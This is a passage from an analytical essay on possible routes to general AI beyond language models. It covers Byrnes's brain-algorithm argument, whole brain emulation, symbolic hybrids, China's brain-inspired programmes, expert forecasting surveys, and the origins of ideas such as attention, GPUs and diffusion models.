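where t is the right answer and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the perceptron wrongly answers 0, the weights on its active inputs go up, which makes it more likely to answer 1 next time. If it was right, t − y is zero and nothing changes.

Transformer recounts that the New York Times called Rosenblatt's design "the embryo of an electronic computer" that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But a single layer of these units can't learn some simple rules, such as answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. By the time Rosenblatt died in 1971, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. He had the right basic idea about half a century before there was enough data and computing power to show how good it was. His example is a better reason to look to psychology for ideas than to expect psychologists to build the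 system.

Temporal-difference learning, which the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, is a more complicated precedent. It lets a system learn to forecast reward before the reward arrives:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the system's forecast of future reward from its current situation, s. The system then moves to a new situation, s′, and receives a reward, r, which may be zero. γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things went than forecast.

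Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first it forecasts nothing, so all the values are zero. With α = 0.1, the first drop changes the value of the light to

0 + 0.1 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.1

On the next trial the error falls to 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. After many trials the value is close to 1, and the juice causes almost no error because the monkey expects it. The error now occurs when the light goes on, because the forecast jumps then. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

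The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in monkeys as they learned that a light signaled juice. Early in training the cells fired at the juice. Later they fired at the light, and they went quiet when the expected juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matches temporal-difference learning.

In this case the idea went from AI to neuroscience, so the algorithm isn't evidence that dopamine research advances AI. Psychology did contribute, because Sutton and Barto started from theories of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. The match between the algorithm and dopamine activity also shows that the brain uses at least one learning rule that can be written as a one-line equation.

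### Byrnes's simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that human intelligence as a whole has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. He thinks the models' developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

Byrnes's evidence starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which handles vision, language, planning and much else. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he believes it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns different things in different places. Some experiments support him. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally processes sound, which then developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as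 cells in the visual cortex do. These cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex, though, so the regions probably aren't identical to begin with.

Byrnes says that readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform can consider the whole brain instead, because its design has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or some 750 megabytes, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to list them all, so it must contain a more compact recipe for growing a brain that learns. Evolution also had little time to add to that recipe after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any direct connection to life on the savannah.

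This is a good argument that a fairly compact general learning algorithm exists, but a weaker argument that language models are missing one. The code that trains a transformer is far smaller than the genome, so compactness doesn't distinguish brains from language models. Byrnes also credits the brain with some things that came from accumulated culture. People with brains much like ours lived for most of 300,000 years without farming, and they built rockets only after thousands of years of writing and teaching.

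Byrnes could answer that a language model starts with nearly all of that culture in its training data and still can't do what people do with it. His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Current systems are far from passing it, since in mid-2026 even the best of them failed most of the much smaller jobs in the Remote Labor Index.

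Byrnes also gives an example that doesn't depend on culture. When deaf children in Nicaragua came together in new schools, with no sign language to copy, they created one with its own grammar. A language model that had never seen a grammatical sentence wouldn't start producing them. Byrnes concludes that imitation is the wrong way to understand how brains learn. He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge.

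That ceiling looks less certain than it did in 2025, because language models have since found mathematical results that nobody had written down. Those results came partly from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which Byrnes did consider. He wrote that it would never be enough, but said that he wouldn't argue the point there and that people would find out quite soon.

### Why nobody has found it

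One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. But he points to exceptions in which a simple idea took a long time to find, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, and the theory of cause and effect that Judea Pearl and others worked out after statisticians had been confused about it for decades.

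The residual connection is a better comparison than Pearl's work, and both are better than suitcases, because nobody was spending billions on ways to move luggage. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. This takes one line of code, but neural-network researchers had been working for more than half a century before it became standard.

Another of Byrnes's examples may now weaken his argument. He pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize that had been on offer for years, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant. If the proof that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is correct, there was an answer to be found, but a language model helped to find it.

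Ajeya Cotra had raised a more quantitative version of the objection in a draft report on AI timelines. She estimated that simulating a brain from birth to adulthood would take about 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Llama 3 took, and then allowed for computers being perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Even so, there was a fair chance that a rich company could already have afforded to train a brain-like system, and none had. Byrnes answers in an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, that companies can't run an algorithm before anybody has discovered it. That's logically sound, but it also means that failures so far can't count against his theory, however many there are.

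Other critics accept that a new algorithm may be coming but say it would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes replies that kinds of machine learning can differ in important ways. In 2020, OpenAI researchers plotted performance against size for transformers and for an older type of network and got different curves, so the scaling laws of one method need not apply to the next. Byrnes expects the new method to need far less computing power than language models and to be much harder to make safe.

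The 2020 comparison shows that methods can differ, but not by how much, and both of its networks came from mainstream AI research. Byrnes bases his own estimate on his views about what the brain computes, but he also admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of contradictory theories of what its layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models with no practical use. The failure to explain the cortex after decades of work and billions of dollars is the most serious objection to expecting general AI from neuroscience soon. A correct and complete theory would be easy to recognise, because a program that implemented it could learn to see, speak and reason.

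### Copying the algorithm or copying the brain

Byrnes wants people to distinguish brain-like AI, which would use the brain's learning principles, from a simulation of its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds. It could also simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which would give the same answer far more slowly. Similarly, a circuit of 30 neurons may do nothing except produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer who understood that could replace it with

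y = sin(ωt + φ)

where ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ its starting point. Most of the biological detail would then be unnecessary.

Many researchers on brain-like AI work with spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses, as neurons do, instead of passing on a number at every step. Some also train their networks with local rules instead of the usual method, which sends error signals backwards through the whole network. Under one such rule, a connection gets stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. *Recent advances and future prospects* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of the field, lists the hoped-for benefits as low energy use, strong generalisation, continual learning and robust adaptation to complex environments. Critics find most of these missing from language models, but no brain-like system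 is among the leading general models of 2026.

Whole brain emulation would copy everything in the brain that might matter instead of searching for principles. Researchers would first preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, or wiring map. Researchers would then write rules for when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects its neighbours, and run the result on a computer with a real or virtual body. A faithful emulation of a capable person would be general AI almost by definition, even if nobody understood how it worked.

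So far the maps are of very small brains. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces a full map of one insect's brain and says that maps of a zebrafish brain and part of a mouse brain are on the way, but that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Researchers have also mapped part of a mouse's visual cortex, which many once thought impossible, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Supercomputers can already run simplified models as large as a mammal's brain, but a model can have as many neurons as an animal's brain without behaving like the animal.

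A map of a brain's wiring is also far from a working copy of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet models of it still reproduce only specific behaviours. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives two reasons. No one has recorded every pulse from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, so modellers can't fully check a simulation against a real brain. Most wiring maps also lack information about molecules. Because of these molecules, two connections that look alike under a microscope can have quite different effects. The molecules also help determine how each connection changes with experience, so without them an emulation of a person might be unable to learn a new job.

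Cheaper methods, such as expansion microscopy, may help. Researchers swell the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a summary of the report, says many experts hope to combine expansion microscopy with labels for particular proteins, which would show both the wiring and some of the missing chemistry.

The boldest claim comes from a start-up, Eon Systems, which in March 2026 announced an emulated fruit fly brain that controls a virtual body. According to The Decoder, the emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon built much of it from other people's published work, including the fly's connectome, a model of the fly's brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and a simulator of its body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reports that the brain model predicted motor behaviour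 with 95% accuracy before it had a body. That is impressive for a model built largely from a wiring map, but producing several behaviours is much easier than reproducing a fly. The connections in Shiu's model also don't change with experience.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse has about 560 times as many neurons as the fly, and a human has over 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Emulation has the most clearly defined goal of the brain-based routes to general AI, but it is probably the furthest from reaching it.

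### Networks with explicit concepts

Cognitive science suggests a third route, which is to keep the neural network and add explicit concepts for it to reason with. This revives part of symbolic AI, the approach that had displaced Rosenblatt's. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they identify bacterial infections and turned the answers into a program with hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the program's reasoning, but it contained only the knowledge that the doctors could put into words.

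A modern hybrid might store its knowledge as a graph, with concepts as points and relations as links. If the graph links "whale" to "mammal" and "mammal" to "breathes air", a simple program can work out that whales breathe air. Anyone who finds a mistake can correct the link, whereas a language model doesn't store the fact in any single place. The hybrid would use a language model to read ordinary text, suggest new links and explain the results.

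Yuan Cao, a co-founder of Unreasonable Labs and a critic of frozen weights, believes that the mind works by continually revising a graph of this kind. He suggests that our ancestors may have arrived at concepts such as number and entropy by adding new points to it. His company raised $13.5 million in March to develop a hybrid, a little over 1% of what David Silver raised for reinforcement learning the following month. It has not yet shown that its method finds ideas that an ordinary language model would miss.

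Mathematics is a better test of hybrids of neural networks and explicit logic in general. AlphaProof relied on Lean's strict logic, but a year later a language model did better at the International Mathematical Olympiad without it. Lean is still valuable for checking proofs. So far, explicit logic has been more useful for catching a network's mistakes than for improving its reasoning.

### China's other routes

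Much of the best-documented support for brain-inspired AI comes from China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tracked this support for years through Chinese-language papers, speeches and government plans. Hannas and Chang date Chinese efforts to connect neuroscience and AI to at least 1999, and note that a 2006 national science plan listed brain science and cognition among its top research priorities. The government's 2017 AI plan named brain-inspired AI as a path to general AI.

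*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of leading scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI. He compares China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants systems that do many tasks with little data, guided by built-in values that give them reasons to explore. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a platform for general AI out of spiking networks and thinks only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and evolution will be truly meaningful and beneficial. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming propose using rules found in biology to improve or replace the standard training method.

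Other critics are less absolute. Tang Jie, founder of the language-model company Zhipu, thinks scaling "still has a long way to go" but doubts that it will be enough, and he expects useful hints from the brain. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine three routes: large models, bodies that learn by reinforcement, and brain emulation.

Zhu's criticism that language models lack mathematical reasoning is hard to maintain after the results of 2026. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, made a criticism that has held up better, that the models are prone to catastrophic forgetting. This means that a neural network tends to lose old skills when it trains on new ones, which is one reason why developers freeze a model's weights. In 2023 Xu and Zhang Tielin published a brain-inspired algorithm that reduces the problem and needs little computation.

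To see whether research matched the rhetoric, CSET searched for Chinese papers on general AI and language models and picked out 24 that address the models' weaknesses. Only three have "brain-inspired" in the title, and several are about ordinary ways to improve language models, such as more efficient fine-tuning. The list shows that Chinese scientists know the weaknesses well, but it doesn't show that most of them are looking for a replacement for language models.

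In China, funding is easier to find for robots than for brain-like AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces government support for embodied AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated world. In 2023 Beijing's city government called for work on embodied and brain-like intelligence as "new paths" to general AI. Its February 2025 plan was much more specific about robots, setting targets of 10,000 in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). A month later, embodied AI appeared in the national government's annual work report for the first time. The current Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, also supports embodied AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a passage from the plan that also calls for exploring pathways to general AI and developing large models.

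*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the most unusual project, a "social simulator" that Zhu and his colleagues are building in Wuhan. Its virtual population of millions should behave like real people, so officials could use it to predict how the public would react to a policy. The developers also hope that an AI which helps to run a city, and learns from what happens, will become more general. Running a city would give the AI data that no other laboratory has. But a tool for monitoring and managing a population is attractive to the Chinese government whether or not it leads to general AI, so the funding is little evidence of how promising the scientific idea is.

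The same doubt applies to the robots. The Berlin think tank MERICS says China's leaders see economic growth and greater economic and military power as the benefits of embodied AI, and it mentions general AI only as a possibility. The CSET researchers themselves accept that the work may just produce better robots.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it spends on each route to general AI. William Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30% to 40% of state spending on general AI might go to alternatives to large models, but he based this on the number of items in funding documents, which counts small and large grants equally. Paper counts are not much more informative. CSET found 850 Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 on what it considered precursors of general AI, but that category included pattern recognition and language models.

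China's support still matters for a forecast because it sustains research that might struggle to attract private investors. If language models plateau, China will have trained people and working laboratories in several alternatives. American restrictions on chip exports give China another reason to look for methods that need less computing power.

### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers cite Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* against ideas from cognitive science. Sutton had noticed that researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. In chess, for instance, programs that relied on massive search beat those that tried to reproduce a grandmaster's understanding. The medical program with its hundreds of rules was another attempt to build in human knowledge.

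The lesson is a serious reason to doubt hybrids, at least if people have to design the concepts. It applies less to Byrnes, because he is looking for a general learning algorithm, which could benefit from more computing power as much as any other. Sutton's own career shows the difference, since he took a learning rule from the study of animals and left the machine to learn everything else.

The difficulty is that the brain combines built-in knowledge with the ability to learn. Newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces, so evolution has evidently built in some knowledge. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in a human world. An instinct for faces, for example, doesn't help anyone predict how a protein folds. If he's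 right, much of our sample efficiency comes from built-in knowledge, and a machine with only the learning algorithm would need far more experience than a child does.

Marblestone also thinks that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". Language models pick up roughly normal human values from the text they imitate, which gives developers a starting point that a system learning mostly from its own experience and rewards would lack. He suggests that the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. Byrnes hopes that the people looking for the brain's algorithm keep failing until someone has a good plan for making it safe. These concerns aren't reasons to think the approach won't work. They might slow progress if they led researchers to keep their results to themselves, but Byrnes sees researchers publishing their experiments openly, often in the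 sincere belief that their methods will be safer than language models.

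## Past forecasts and the origins of AI's main ideas

Experts were predicting the route to general AI long before language models became dominant, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. The history of AI's main ideas is also useful evidence, because it shows how often they came from other fields.

### What experts expected in 2012

The most detailed forecast dates from just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 replies. Of these, 72 came from people at conferences on general AI in Oxford, 43 from people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 from members of a Greek AI association, and 29 from the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

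The survey described a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it. These were some of the answers:

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that integrate several abilities | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
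| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

Cognitive architectures of this kind are programs that combine modules such as memory, perception and planning, often following a psychological theory. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 listed options as they liked, and they ticked nearly five on average. The third of respondents who chose "unknown methods" were ticking one of these options, which was easy to add to their other choices, rather than writing in that something new was needed.

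The wording also mattered a lot. Embodied systems got more than eight times as many votes as robotics, although a robot is the standard example of an embodied system. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven later said that there would never be a 50% chance of such a machine. Perhaps the others meant that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom gave little weight to the specific options, which they had included partly to get respondents thinking before asking them for dates.

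The four groups gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which got votes from 46% of the respondents at the general AI conferences and from none of the most-cited authors. The two smallest groups had only 26 and 29 replies, so the survey could have missed fairly large differences. Respondents put cognitive science first, but only 14 of them were psychologists or cognitive scientists and 107 were computer scientists, so loyalty to their own discipline doesn't explain the ranking.

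In hindsight, neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets were the best choices. AlexNet had just combined all three, and language models later combined them on a far larger scale. The three came fourth, fifth and sixth, each with over a third of the votes. None of the top three choices is central to the leading systems of 2026, but they could still turn out to be right, since the question was about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

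The survey had no option for predicting text, translating languages or learning from reward. Someone who foresaw ChatGPT in detail could only have ticked the options for neural networks and datasets, or the vague one for other methods known to at least one investigator. The neural networks option was also very broad. It covered LeCun's image recognisers, the spiking networks of neuroscience and designs nobody had thought of yet, such as the transformer.

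An older poll, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, measured expectations about the brain more directly. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 16 of 89 people said that researchers already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, or would within ten years. Those 16 were wrong, but about half of those who answered said it would take at least a hundred years or never happen.

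### The 76% and the 95%

The most quoted recent figure on the same question comes from a survey of AI researchers for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% of its respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

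The 76% figure is real, but people often overstate it. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students, and they chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% on embodied AI, and 36% in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share for general AI was in the same range, the 76% is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people, who were probably unusually interested in the topic.

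The headlines also changed the meaning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed "current AI approaches" to language models, and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* turned a doubt about whether scaling is enough into a claim that the path is wrong. The 76% includes both researchers who expect language models to need one more big idea and those who would abandon them altogether.

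The survey took place before the results of 2026, and later evidence has already cast doubt on a related answer. When AAAI asked how much of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (based on explicit rules), 61.8% of respondents said at least half. A few months after the report came out in March 2025, OpenAI achieved a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad without using formal logic. Olympiad problems test only one kind of reasoning, but it is the kind for which one would most expect symbolic methods to be necessary.

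Forecasters on the website Metaculus seem at first to contradict the AAAI respondents. Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* collected answers from 267 Metaculus forecasters, and in November 2024 their median probability was 95%. The mean was about 85%, which implies that the less confident half averaged about 70% to 75%.

The two results are compatible because deep learning is much broader than scaling. LeCun's JEPA is deep learning, and so are AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2. If a descendant of V-JEPA 2 became the first general AI, both the 76% and the 95% would look right. Among the routes in the earlier sections, only some versions of brain-like AI, whole brain emulation and heavily symbolic hybrids would clearly surprise the Metaculus forecasters. The 95% is therefore good evidence about the kind of software to expect, but little evidence about which field will provide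 the missing idea, if there is one.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own, much larger survey in mid-2024, with 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers. They asked about risks, benefits and responsibilities rather than asking for predictions, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. This is a good reason not to treat a confident forecast as a sign of expertise, but forecasts can still be useful because funders and governments have to decide what to support.

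### Where the main ideas came from

Outsiders have a better historical record than either survey would suggest. The table below traces ten ideas behind current AI. "Years between" is the number of years from an early form of the idea in its original field to the version that AI researchers took up. Both dates involve some judgement.

| Idea | Field of origin | Who developed it for AI | Years between |
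|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Neurophysiology and logic (1943) | Frank Rosenblatt (1958) | 15 |
| Predicting text from its statistics | Information theory (1948) | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, with a neural network (2003) | 55 |
| Backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the layers | Control theory (1960) | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams (1986) | 26 |
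| Convolutional layers | Neuroscience of vision (1962) | Yann LeCun and colleagues (1989) | 27 |
| Temporal-difference learning | Psychology of animal learning (1972) | Richard Sutton (1988) | 16 |
| Diffusion models | Statistical physics (1997) | Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2015) | 18 |
| Graphics processors | Video games (1999) | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton (2012) | 13 |
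| Attention | Machine translation (2014) | Google researchers, in the transformer (2017) | 3 |
| Residual connections | Image recognition (2015) | The same Google researchers (2017) | 2 |
| Learning from human preferences | Reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots (2017) | OpenAI, for language models (2019) | 2 |

Seven of the ten ideas started outside AI, but not all seven were taken directly from other fields. In 1960 Henry Kelley, an aerospace engineer, worked out how to improve a flight path by calculating backwards from its end, using mathematics close to backpropagation. Several people found versions of the method independently, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams didn't need Kelley's work to find theirs. So although the idea appeared first in control theory, AI didn't necessarily get it from there.

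The ideas that started inside AI spread within three years, while those from outside took 13 to 55 years. The apparent shift toward ideas that come from within the field and spread quickly may be partly an illusion, because a table made in 2026 leaves out recent discoveries from other fields that haven't reached AI yet. If a discovery from 2015 takes 27 years to reach AI, as the work on vision did, it won't arrive until 2042.

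Nearly all the people in the third column were working on neural networks or machine learning when they developed the idea. Rosenblatt and Rumelhart were psychologists, but they were already building networks. None of the neurophysiologists, information theorists or game designers in the table developed the AI version without joining the people who worked on learning machines. Other fields have often found the idea or supplied the material but have rarely built the system.

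### Graphics processors

The games industry unintentionally gave AI cheap arithmetic. In 1999 NVIDIA released the GeForce 256, which it advertised as the first graphics processing unit, or GPU. A game that draws 60 pictures a second at 1,024 by 768 pixels must calculate about 47 million pixels every second, using much the same short routine for each. A GPU suits this work because it has many simple cores that do the same calculation on different numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that can handle almost any task.

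A neural network requires the same kind of calculation. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each takes a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. In 2004 two Korean researchers, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung, ran a small network on a graphics card and reported that it was about 20 times faster. This was awkward to program because the card could only draw images. Programmers had to store the network's weights as if they were the surface pattern of an object in a game, have the card draw the result, and read the answer from the colours.

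NVIDIA removed this obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, software that let people program its chips for general calculations. CUDA grew out of a similar language that Ian Buck had created as a graphics researcher at Stanford. NVIDIA intended it for scientists and engineers who ran heavy simulations, few of whom cared about neural networks. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng, also at Stanford, reported that a GPU could train a four-layer network with 100 million weights in about a day, compared with several weeks on an ordinary processor. AlexNet, which was also trained on GPUs, followed in 2012.

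Anyone who followed video games in 2005 could see that graphics cards were rapidly getting faster. To see what this meant for AI, they also had to believe in neural networks, and most AI researchers didn't. The useful knowledge was split between two groups, and the first to benefit were those who already had a method that lacked only computing power.

Sara Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Spiking networks, one of the brain-based routes, can't use much of a GPU's capacity for large, regular multiplications, so their poor results so far partly reflect the available chips. However, any group that wants to replace the transformer in the next few years will probably have to use the hardware that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on to support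 transformers.

### Attention and the transformer

The transformer came from attempts to fix a fault in translation programs. In 2014 several groups translated sentences with a pair of neural networks. The first read the sentence word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers, and the second wrote a translation from that list. The list was the same length for "Good morning" as for a 50-word sentence from a parliamentary debate, and translation quality dropped as sentences got longer.

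Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, wanted the second network to be able to look back at the original. He later told Karpathy that he had thought of the translation exercises he did at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two sentences. In the method he published with Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, the network gives every source word j a score, s(j), for its relevance to the next word of the translation, and turns the scores into weights:

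w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σₖ exp(s(k))

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the program is translating "la maison bleue" and has written "the". If the scores are 0 for "la", 1 for "maison" and 3 for "bleue", the weights are about 4%, 11% and 84%. The program mixes the codes of the three words in those proportions, so the result is mostly the code for "bleue", and it writes "blue". It learns to give useful scores because they improve its translations, without being told which words correspond.

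On a standard test of English to French translation, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. An older program with no neural network at its core still did better, scoring 33.3, mainly because the new one couldn't handle rare words. To a reader in 2014, attention would have looked like a clever fix to a method that still trailed the older one.

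Attention also built on earlier work in machine translation. By the early 1990s, IBM researchers had shown that a program could learn from translated texts which words correspond, a task they called alignment. Attention is a softer form of alignment, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio used the word "align" in the title of their paper.

Three years later, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, kept the attention and removed the part that processed text word by word. In the older networks, the calculation for the fiftieth word could not start until the forty-ninth was done. A transformer compares all the words with each other at the same time, so a GPU can process a whole training sentence at once. The largest version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, over two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues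 planned to try it on images, audio and video. OpenAI used a transformer for its first GPT model the next year.

Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict a true paradigm change, and they expect one to come when people reach the limits of the current method. The attention mechanism partly fits this account. Translation quality measurably fell as sentences got longer, so a forecaster could have predicted that someone would fix the problem. But nobody could reasonably have predicted that the fix would also work for computer code, protein sequences and pictures.

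The example of machine translation supports looking for new ideas in applied parts of AI that have a persistent, measurable problem, more than it supports looking in a distant science. Machine translation was a well-established part of language research, and neural-network researchers who had recently started working on it transformed it.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most of today's synthetic pictures and video, came more clearly from physics. Physicists describe the way a drop of ink spreads evenly through water as a long series of small random steps. In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published an equation that connects such processes, which are out of balance while they happen, to the balanced states at either end.

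Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had a doctorate in biophysics, saw a use for this in machine learning. In 2015 he and three colleagues proposed gradually destroying pictures with random noise, as the water destroys the drop, and training a network to undo each step. This is feasible because each step only requires removing a little noise, which is easy, whereas turning pure noise into a face in one step would be nearly impossible.

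In the later version by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel (2020), training works like this:

1. Take a picture, x, and pick a random stage of the process.
2. Mix the picture with random noise, ε, to get √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε, where a falls from nearly 1 at the first stage to nearly 0 at the last.
3. Give the network the mixture and the stage, and have it guess the noise.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the guess and ε.

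Ho, Jain and Abbeel used 1,000 stages, after which the original picture makes up less than 1% of the mixture. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back through the stages. At each stage, it removes some of the noise that the network estimates is in the picture and adds a little fresh noise.

The 2015 paper attracted little attention at first because another type of image generator, in which two networks are trained against each other, made sharper pictures. Diffusion models caught up in 2020 and overtook it over the next year or so. Researchers then applied them to proteins, as in AlphaFold 3.

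So the idea took 18 years to get from physics into machine learning and another five to become competitive. Reading physics journals would have given little warning, since Jarzynski's equation has nothing to do with pictures. The transfer needed someone who knew both fields, and machine-learning researchers who kept improving the method when its results were mediocre. So far, diffusion has mattered far more for making images than for reasoning, since nearly all leading language models still write one token at a time.

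### Do outsiders make the breakthroughs?

Three large studies of other sciences suggest that outsiders are unusually good at some kinds of discovery. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged their entries without knowing who had sent them. The further a problem was from a contestant's field, the more likely the contestant was to win. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani connect to women's position outside the inner circle of science.

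The blind judging makes this convincing, but the selection of problems favored outsiders who knew a trick from another field. Companies tended to post problems that their own specialists had failed to solve, so the specialists had already tried many of the field's standard methods. Contestants on InnoCentive also needed only an idea and perhaps a small experiment, and did not have to train a $100 million model to show that the idea worked.

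Language models resemble those problems in that specialists have left some difficulties unsolved. For example, thousands of specialists have worked on continual learning without finding a fully satisfactory method, so an outsider may have a better chance than usual of contributing there. The chance is probably much worse for making training runs more efficient, where specialists are still making steady progress.

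Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied a different obstacle in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published much less in the field. Other scientists published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and wrote papers that were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The effect was weaker where the leader's collaborators still had a lot of influence over journals and grants.

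Most of these newcomers were outsiders only in the sense that they were life scientists who had not worked with the leader, and many had moved from a neighbouring topic. The comparison with AI is also loose, since AI's mainstream has formed around a method rather than a person. But if a dominant group discourages newcomers even when they have good ideas, the small number of successful alternatives to language models is weaker evidence against those alternatives than it seems. A plateau in language models might then have an effect like a leader's death, by making people willing to fund and publish other approaches.

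*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (Shi and Evans, 2023), the broadest of the three, analysed tens of millions of papers and patents. Its model estimates how likely a paper's keywords are to appear together, and how likely the journals it cites are to be cited together. A paper that combines "ink", "entropy" and "photograph" would be more surprising than one that combines "protein" with "folding". Papers with improbable combinations were more likely to be among the 10% most cited, and they arose most often when scientists from one field published a solution for readers in a distant one.

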